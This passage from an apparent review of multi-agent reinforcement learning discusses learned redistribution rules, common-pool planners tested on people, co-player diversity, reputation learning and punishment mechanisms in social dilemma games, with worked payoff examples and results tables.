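Koster, Balaguer and colleagues accounted for the grouping in their main tests and still found the learned rule significantly more popular than each standard rule. They reported a sample of 2,508 people for the first three comparisons, but the votes add up to 3,260. The liberal egalitarian rule came closest to the learned rule. When the other players received only 2 coins each, the learned rule won 47% of the vote against it, and the difference between the two was not reliable.

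The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They gave poorer players less credit for contributing most of what they had than the learned rule did.

### Changing only the simulated players

The comparison with rational players is the most direct evidence on whether the choice of simulated players matters. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a second redistribution rule in the same way, but with virtual players that had learned to maximise their own returns rather than to imitate people. They then had new participants try both rules.

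When players started with unequal amounts, the rule learned with rational players paid most of the fund to the three poorer players. Those players held three of the four votes, but the rule lost the vote to the human-trained rule. The richer player soon stopped contributing, and the whole group, including the poorer players, ended up with less. When everyone started with 10 coins, the two rules performed almost identically, and the human-trained rule won 48% of 148 votes.

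A rule learned with reward maximisers therefore worked on people in one condition and suited them less well in others. The experiment doesn't show which difference between people and maximisers was responsible. It also tested both rules only on people. Testing them on rational players too would show whether the losing rule was better suited to the players it was learned with or was simply worse.

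The result also matters for the tax trial, because Zheng, Trott and colleagues had no tax schedule learned with imitations of people. We don't know how much better such a schedule might have done than Camelback.

### Managing a common pool

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, applied a similar method to a shared resource that can run out. A pool starts at its maximum of 200 units. In each round, a planner hands out units to four players, who keep some and return the rest, which grows by 40%. The game ends if the pool empties.

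If every player keeps 29% of their allocation and returns 71%, the returned share grows back to the full amount and the group can go on indefinitely. A player who keeps more can earn more than the others, but the pool shrinks if everyone does.

The researchers trained virtual players on 537 games played by people, including 234 under a prototype of the learned planner. They then trained a new planner with these virtual players to maximise the total players kept over 40 rounds. This planner could use the history of the game, unlike the redistribution rule from 2022, which used only the current round.

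In the first experiment, 640 people played in 160 groups, with 40 groups under each of four planners, one learned and three designed by hand. The hand-designed planners divided the pool equally, in proportion to what each player had just returned, or by an even mixture of the two. The players' total was about 150% higher under the learned planner than under the proportional one, which was the best of the hand-designed three.

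The learned planner also produced less inequality than the proportional one. Its Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount, was just over 0.2, compared with just under 0.4 for the proportional planner. Under the proportional planner, a player who returned nothing received nothing in later rounds and could never rejoin. At least one player was still active in round 40 in 60% of its games, but all four never were. Under the learned planner, at least one player was still active in round 40 in 65% of games, and all four were active in 55% of those.

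The learned planner divided the pool more equally when it was full and was stricter when it was low. It also excluded players who returned too little, usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer.

### A simple rule in place of the network

Koster, Pîslar and colleagues turned these observations into a formula that they could explain to players. With $R$ units in the pool, player $i$ receives

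$$e_i = w\,\frac{R}{4} + (1-w)\,R\,\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}, \qquad w = \left(\frac{R}{200}\right)^{22},$$

where $c_i$ is what the player returned in the previous round. The weight $w$ controls how equal the division is. A player who returned nothing would receive 50 units from a full pool, about 15 from a pool of 190, about 4 from a pool of 180, and almost nothing from a pool of 150. The planner is therefore close to proportional until the pool is nearly full, when it brings excluded players back with enough units to take part again.

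The exponent of 22 gave the highest total with virtual players, so this rule also came partly from the simulation. But it has only one fitted number, which leaves little room to adapt to the habits of particular players.

We can convert the reported rank-test results into the chance that a randomly chosen group under one planner earns more than a randomly chosen group under the other, where 50% means no difference. The margin of error is roughly 13 percentage points with 40 groups per planner and roughly 9 with 80.

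| Comparison of players' total | Groups per planner | Chance that the first earns more |
|---|---|---|
| Learned planner and proportional, first experiment | 40 | 71% |
| Learned planner and proportional, second experiment | 40 | 69% |
| Simple rule and proportional, second experiment | 40 | 66% |
| Retrained planner and simple rule, third experiment | 80 | 61% |

In the second experiment, the totals under the simple rule and the learned planner did not differ significantly, and the simple rule led to less inequality. With 40 groups each, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference. The researchers then trained a new planner on all 990 games collected so far and compared it with the simple rule in twice as many groups. The new planner produced a somewhat higher total but considerably more inequality.

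Participants rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more eager to play with it again. Part of this may have come from the instructions, because players under the simple rule read how it worked, while players under the learned planner read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible.

The other two projects offer weaker evidence on simple rules. The liberal egalitarian formula came close to the learned redistribution rule without training. Camelback was a simplified version of a planner that changed its rates, but the trial did not compare it with the full planner.

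### Maximisers respond to anything, imitators only to what they know

Economists have long objected to designing policy from past behaviour alone, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. Zheng, Trott and colleagues argued in 2022 that simulations with reward-maximising agents avoid this problem, known as the Lucas critique, because the agents adapt along with the policy. Such agents can work out a response to any tax, even one nobody has tried, but people may respond differently.

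Imitations have the opposite weakness. They respond like people to incentives similar to those in the recorded games, but their predictions may be wrong for other incentives. The search can then select a rule that appears to work only because the predictions are wrong. This is the same coverage problem, but in the virtual players rather than the reward function. Both teams led by Koster recognised that their virtual players had to generalise beyond the recorded data, and improved them with new games played under learned rules.

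In the common-pool experiments, the virtual players accurately predicted how people would do under the simple rule, although their training data contained no games with it. This is some evidence that they could generalize to new rules, but the simple rule was fairly similar to those in the data. People had already played with many fixed mixtures of equal and proportional division, and the simple rule differs mainly in changing the mixture during the game.

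### New individuals and new kinds of people

In both imitation studies, the test participants came from the same countries and similar crowdsourcing sites as the people whose games trained the virtual players. They were new individuals (the 2022 team could not completely rule out repeat players), but probably not a new kind of recipient. MERMAIDE adapted well to new learners of a familiar type but poorly to a new learning rule. That result and the redistribution rule learned with rational players are both reasons for caution. People who differ enough from British and American online workers might respond badly to the human-trained rule too, for example if they see less reason to punish free riders.

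The evidence on length of play is better. In a fourth experiment, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues had groups play three games in a row under either the retrained planner or the proportional one. Each game lasted at least 25 rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round. The chance that a group under the retrained planner earned more than one under the proportional planner was about 64% in the first game, 82% in the second and 89% in the third. Totals rose over the three games under the retrained planner and fell under the proportional one, even though the instructions for the proportional planner explained that keeping 29% would sustain the pool.

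The benefit therefore did not depend on players being new to the planner, at least within a single session. The tax trial provides less evidence about the effect of experience. Its simulated workers had learned to pay less tax by alternating between high and low incomes. People had only 30 seconds per tax period and played one five-minute episode under each tax system, so they had little chance to discover such strategies.

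Stakes were low in all three projects. The redistribution game paid up to £8 for 20 to 30 minutes, and the common-pool game about £15 an hour. People might contribute less, or try harder to exploit the rules, if the game affected a large part of their income.

The two imitation studies also share several researchers and much of their method, so the second is not an independent confirmation of the first. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, reviews the wider field, including learned auctions and tax policies. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the common-pool problem to networks in which each node is both an individual and a local pool. It tests whether a learned planner can sustain cooperation when exchange is local and some nodes have more connections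 than others. Testing a planner on more games does not show whether it works with a wider range of people.

Both teams led by Koster published their data, so other researchers could retrain the virtual players without, say, the most generous participants and check whether the learned rule changes. They could not compare age groups or other demographic groups with this data, because neither team recorded participants' demographics.

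## Do varied co-players or adaptive incentives remove the need for separation?

Learning a reward separately from the policies takes many extra training runs, so a method that needs fewer runs would be useful. One option is to keep joint learning but vary the co-players. Another is to let the incentives adapt to whoever is present. Experiments from 2026 give both ideas some support, but most of them tested policies or involved learning something other than a reward.

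### A mixed pool of partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained agents on a 100-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half of its episodes against another learning agent and half against a randomly drawn fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents could use the whole history of an episode but were not told which kind of opponent they faced.

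The learning agents came to cooperate with each other without any social reward. They did so with both an ordinary actor-critic method and a new algorithm that trains a network to predict the game and uses its predictions to improve the agent's choices.

Cooperation disappeared when Weis and colleagues trained agents only against one other learner, though this change also removed the new algorithm's initial training on games between fixed strategies. It also disappeared when they kept the pool of varied co-players but told each agent at the start of an episode whom it was playing. Variety alone was therefore not enough, because the agents also had to work out how to respond from their opponents' behaviour.

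This skill is useful because of how the researchers drew the fixed strategies. They chose every probability uniformly at random, so on average an opponent was as likely to cooperate after a defection as after cooperation. An agent that ignored its opponent's behaviour would do best against these strategies by always defecting. But some of them do reward cooperation, and an agent that recognises those within a few rounds can earn more by cooperating.

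### From extortion to cooperation

Weis and colleagues attributed the cooperation to a chain of three steps, which they tested one at a time. They first trained an agent only against fixed strategies, and it learned to find the best response within an episode. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, which learned to extort it by making cooperation just worthwhile for the frozen agent while keeping most of the gain. Finally, they trained two extorting agents against each other, and both became more cooperative.

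To see how extortion works with the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs used earlier, suppose the extorter cooperates with probability 0.6 after the other player cooperates, and never after it defects. Each time the other player cooperates, it loses 1 point but gains an expected 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points in the next round. A player that adapts will therefore learn to cooperate every time, earning −1.8 per round while the extorter earns −0.6. If both defected, each would earn −2, so the extorter gains 1.4 points per round from extortion and the other player only 0.2.

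When two extorters meet, each earns more by cooperating more often, because the other responds to its cooperation. Learning therefore pushes both towards cooperation.

This is evidence that agents that learn together don't have to end up suited only to each other. The agents could also respond well to particular fixed strategies, even though they were very unlikely to have met those exact strategies in training. But these strategies came from the same family as the training ones, in which five numbers define each strategy.

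### What a learned reward would need from a pool

Weis and colleagues trained only policies, so their experiment had no learned reward to overfit. A researcher could use the same kind of pool to learn an intrinsic reward by scoring each candidate reward on how well agents trained with it do against many different strategies.

However, a pool of fixed strategies would be useless for an incentive function, because incentives work only on recipients that learn. The pool would have to contain learners with different costs, starting policies and learning rules.

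To tell these recipients apart, the incentive function would also need to take more of their history as input than LIO's does. Otherwise, training with varied recipients could teach it a payment that suits most of them, like the 1.6 in the lever game, but not a different payment for each.

One could measure the benefit of variety by training one incentive function with a single recipient and another with a varied pool of recipients, for the same number of episodes, and then testing both on fresh learners from outside the pool.

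### Earlier experiments on population diversity

Older results on policies show that how much varied partners help depends on the game. McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained populations of one, two, four or eight agents in four games and then mixed agents from different populations. They measured variety roughly as the probability that two randomly chosen members of a population take different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were more varied in every game, although training did not reward agents for being different.

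| Game | Type | Effect of a larger population on performance |
|---|---|---|
| HarvestPatch | Social dilemma, six players | None detected (p = 1.0) |
| Traffic Navigation | Coordination, eight players | None detected (p = 1.0) |
| Overcooked | Common reward, two players | Improvement (p = 0.008) |
| Capture the Flag | Two teams of two | Rating rose from 751 to 1,123 |

The ratings in Capture the Flag use the Elo system from chess, in which a 372-point gap corresponds to an expected score of about 90%. A population of 16 reached a rating of 1,145, so most of the benefit came from the first few additional partners.

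HarvestPatch matters most here because it is the only social dilemma of the four and resembles Harvest. Agents trained only with copies of themselves did as well there as agents from populations of eight. This may be because it hardly matters who the other agents are if everyone collects apples greedily, as Lanctot and colleagues suggested for Gathering. The experiment could also have missed a small effect, since it had only five runs per population size, compared with 20 in Overcooked.

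Researchers can also create variety by giving agents different social preferences. McKee and colleagues gave the agents in some groups of four an intrinsic reward for reaching a particular division of rewards between themselves and others. Groups whose agents had different targets behaved more variably than groups without the intrinsic reward, but giving all four agents the same target made no significant difference. McKee and colleagues also cite *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020), by an overlapping team, as evidence that groups with varied preferences do better in social dilemmas, including HarvestPatch.

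The researchers set these preferences by hand, so the results show that varied rewards can produce varied policies. To find out whether varied policies produce a more general reward, researchers would need to train one reward function with a varied group and another with a uniform group of the same size, then test both on new agents.

### Learning a reputation rule together with a policy

Joint learning can also aim directly at adaptation. *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduced COOPER, a method in which agents learn how to judge each other while they learn how to act. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. One network updates the scores using reports from neighbours, and another updates them using the agent's last two encounters with its partner. The policy takes the scores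 as input. Both networks and the policy learn from the game's own reward.

COOPER gives its scores to the policy as information and does not add them to any agent's reward, so it does not learn a social reward. But a learned rule for judging others can overfit to particular co-players in much the same way.

Song and colleagues argue that using reputation as a reward can backfire. An earlier method, LR2, multiplies an agent's game reward by $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\xi$, where $\xi$ is its reputation. Suppose an agent cooperates and loses 0.3 points because its partner defects. With a reputation of 1, it learns from the full loss, but with a reputation of 0, it learns from a loss of only 0.15. A better reputation therefore increases the penalty for being exploited. It also increases the gains from mutual cooperation, so the overall effect depends on how often partners cooperate in return.

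To test adaptation, Song and colleagues placed one COOPER agent among nine agents with hand-written rules. In one group, the other agents defected unless their partner's reputation was above 0.5. The COOPER agent learned to cooperate often enough to pass this threshold. The others then began to cooperate with it and, as the good reputations it gave them spread, with each other. In another group, with three kinds of agent, the COOPER agent learned to give each kind a different reputation.

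Joint learning therefore worked with several very different sets of partners, which is evidence that it does not need narrow conditions to succeed. But the COOPER agent trained within each group, so these were not held-out co-players. The experiments show that the method can learn a suitable rule for each group. Testing whether a rule learned in one group works in another would require freezing the rule and moving the agent to another group.

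### How the learned reputation rule could fail

Song and colleagues also trained groups of only COOPER agents. The table shows how often they cooperated in a donation game, in which an agent can give up 0.3 points so that its partner gains 0.5. The agents played on a network in which a few agents had many more connections than the rest.

| Condition during training | Share of cooperative choices |
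|---|---|
| 10 agents, initial reputation 0, honest reports | 0.726 |
| 30 agents | 0.398 |
| 60 agents | 0.336 |
| 10 agents, initial reputation 1 | 0.38 |
| 10 agents, initial reputation −1 | 0.56 |
| 10 agents, random initial reputations | 0.48 |
| 10 agents, which can misreport reputations | 0.47 |

The drops show that the outcome depends heavily on the group and the starting point, but they do not measure overfitting, because the agents in each row trained under that row's condition. All three group sizes had the same number of training steps, so the larger groups may also have needed more training.

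A newcomer might be able to exploit the rule that emerged when every agent was connected to every other. Song and colleagues describe a simplified two-player version in which an agent lowers its partner's score by 1 after cooperating with it and raises the score by 1 after defecting. The agent cooperates if the score is above −0.3 and defects if it is below −0.6. If the score starts at zero, the agent alternates between cooperating and defecting, whatever its partner does. Two such agents cooperate in the same rounds and earn 0.2 points each time, or 0.1 per round on average.

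Song and colleagues argue that neither player can gain by deviating. In their example, a player that defects once and then returns to the rule earns 0.5 points, then loses 0.3, and ends up no better off. But a player that always defects would earn 0.5 points every other round and lose none, for an average of 0.25 per round.

A rule that works among agents that learned it together could therefore fail against a persistent defector. The full method might limit the damage, since its agents also exchange reports and consider their own reputations. Placing a defector among frozen COOPER agents would test whether it does.

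### Training a defection detector before the policies

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, used a method that falls between joint and separate learning. Each agent $i$ first trains a network to identify actions by another agent $j$ that would reduce its own reward. The network outputs a probability for each of $j$'s possible actions, and training maximises

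$$\mathbb{E}\big[-r_i + \beta H\big],$$

where $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward from the game if $j$ takes an action drawn from these probabilities. The entropy $H$, weighted by $\beta$, keeps the network from putting all its probability on a single action. An action counts as a defection if its probability is higher than it would be if all actions were equally likely.

Tang and colleagues then froze this detector and trained the policies. When an agent punishes a defection, both the defector and the punisher lose points, and they lose more for more severe defections. The agent punishes less often if earlier punishments have not reduced defection. This adjustment follows a fixed formula, so the method can respond to new opponents without retraining the detector.

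The next table shows the group's total reward in four games for the full method, used by all agents, and for two versions that each lacked one part.

| Version | Coin | Snowdrift | Stag Hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439.3 |
| Untrained detector | 0.0 | 31.8 | 0.0 | 60.6 |
| Punishes every detected defection | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 438.8 |

The trained detector was essential, but adjusting the frequency of punishment made almost no difference. In these groups, the other agents soon learned not to defect, so there was little left to punish.

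The adjustment mattered with other opponents. Tang and colleagues tested an agent in a public goods game and in Stag Hunt against opponents that always defected, always cooperated or acted at random, and against ordinary learners. The agent did not punish cooperators. It punished defectors often at first, but less once punishment proved ineffective. Without the adjustment, it kept giving up reward to punish opponents that never changed. A designer who saw only the training group's results would have had no reason to keep the adjustment.

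This method offers the most direct evidence in this section that a learned judgement about co-players can work across very different opponents. However, the published opponent tests report how often the agent punished, not how much reward it earned. The detector was also trained separately from the policies, so its success only partly supports joint learning.

The detector may have worked well because an action's immediate harm depends on the game's rules, the situation and everyone else's actions, but not on the policy of the player who takes it. Delayed harm also depends on what the co-players do next, so a detector for delayed harm would be more likely to overfit to them.

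The size of the fine may be another weakness, because Tang and colleagues set it by hand to offset the gain from defecting in each game. In Coin, taking the other agent's coin earns 1 point and the maximum fine is 1.1, the same narrow margin as the payment of 1.1 in the lever game. An unfamiliar agent that valued coins at 2 points would still gain from taking them.

The margin is much wider in the public goods game. With five players, a player who contributes 1 point gets back only 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If the other four each fine anyone who does not contribute, contributing gives a player the higher payoff once each fine is above 0.1. Tang and colleagues used a fine of 0.7. In further runs, a fine of 0.3 produced full cooperation at every punishment cost they tried, while a fine of 0.2 did so only if punishing cost no more than 0.4.

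### Payments that scale with the game

Altmann and colleagues found that LIO's incentives can lose their effect when the game's rewards change in size. Normalising returns, a common way to keep learning stable, preserves how the agents learn, but they point out that it doesn't restore the balance between the game's rewards and the incentives.

Their alternative, DRIVE, replaces learned incentives with a fixed exchange. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. With two agents, the rule adds the difference to the reporting agent's reward and subtracts it from the neighbour's.

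Suppose one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma keeps defecting against a cooperator. The defector reports its reward of 0, and the cooperator, whose average reward is −3, sends back −3. This exchange changes the defector's reward to −3 and the cooperator's to 0. Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does. It earns −1 instead of −3 against a cooperator, and 0 instead of −2 against a defector.

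These differences grow with the game's rewards, but a fixed payment has to be retuned when the rewards change. Altmann and colleagues compared DRIVE with MATE, in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed value. With the original payoffs, the token must be worth at least 1 point to sustain cooperation, and with payoffs five times larger it must be worth at least 5.

DRIVE cannot overfit to co-players because its exchange rule has no learned parameters. But Altmann and colleagues varied the reward scale, not the co-players, and all agents in their DRIVE experiments followed the rule. In their analysis, an agent that sends false reward differences could cause unjustified penalties and undermine cooperation.

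The proof that DRIVE is unaffected by changes of scale also assumes that every agent's rewards are rescaled in the same way. If one agent counts its rewards in cents and another in dollars, equally cooperative agents will report very different amounts, and the rule will treat the difference as unfair. An agent from outside the group could therefore disrupt the exchange even if it reports honestly.

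### Learned rewards for language-model agents

The same question arises when researchers design rewards for conversation. *Sotopia-RL* (2025) trains language models on social tasks with a separate reward for each utterance. The reward combines several measures, including whether the utterance helps maintain the relationship or gain knowledge. According to the paper, both the per-utterance rewards and the multiple measures are critical for stable and effective training.

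This finding concerns how to design the reward. It does not show that the reward would work with partner models that took no part in training. For example, agreeing often might help an agent reach its goal with one partner model but not with another. To test this, researchers would have to train new agents under the frozen reward with unfamiliar partner models.

### The limit of variety

Madhushani, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, tested how far a varied pool prepares an agent for strangers. They gave each member of the pool a different hand-set intrinsic reward,

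$$r_i\cos\theta_i + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta_i,$$

where $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other players. An agent with an angle of 0° is selfish, a positive angle makes it care about others, and a negative angle makes it benefit from their losses. In the two-player games, the pool had four members, with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75°.

Madhushani and colleagues froze the pool, trained a new, selfish agent against it, and then tested that agent with held-out co-players from Melting Pot. In the table, a score of 1 means an agent got the best result of any agent in every test scenario, and 0 means it got the worst.

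| Game | Trained against varied pool | Trained against selfish pool | Selfish pool member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 | 0.850 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 | 0.723 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 | 0.754 |

The varied pool helped slightly in Stag Hunt, where the new agent learned to cooperate with cooperators and mostly defect against defectors. It did not help in the other two games. The differences are small, and the scores are averages of three training runs, with no published margins of error.

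In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the pool contained cooperative and selfish agents, but none changed its behaviour in response to its partner. Here, each player earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. Suppose a pool member cooperates with probability $p$ whatever its partner does. Defecting against it earns $1 + 4p$ on average and cooperating earns $3p$, so defecting is better by $1 + p$ for every value of $p$. Adding thousands of such agents to the pool would therefore still teach the new agent to defect.

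The test scenarios also included tit-for-tat players, which copy their partner's previous move. Over ten rounds with a tit-for-tat player that starts by cooperating, an agent that always cooperates earns 30 points, while one that always defects earns 14 (5 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine). Agents could not learn this advantage of cooperating from the pool because none of its members played tit-for-tat.

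The pool that Weis and colleagues used included strategies that react only to the previous round, each defined by five probabilities. Such a strategy cannot forgive one defection and then defect forever after the second. Melting Pot includes a player that does this, and experience with strategies that remember only one round may not prepare an agent for it.

Partners at different stages of training can be more useful than partners with different preferences. In a five-player game about collecting mushrooms, Madhushani and colleagues added early and half-trained versions of the pool members. The new agent's score rose from 0.619 to 0.764 with the varied pool, and from 0.612 to 0.846 with the selfish one. In the two-player games, the added versions made little difference or slightly lowered the scores. Including recipients at several stages of training could keep a learned incentive function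 from ceasing to reward lever pulls, because a function that had stopped would do badly with the beginners in the pool.

A varied pool helps a learned reward generalize only to recipients similar to those in the pool, and separate learning has the same limit. In the lever game, adding more recipients with costs between 0.5 and 1.5 would not raise the payment above 1.6, so a recipient with a cost of 2.5 would still refuse it.
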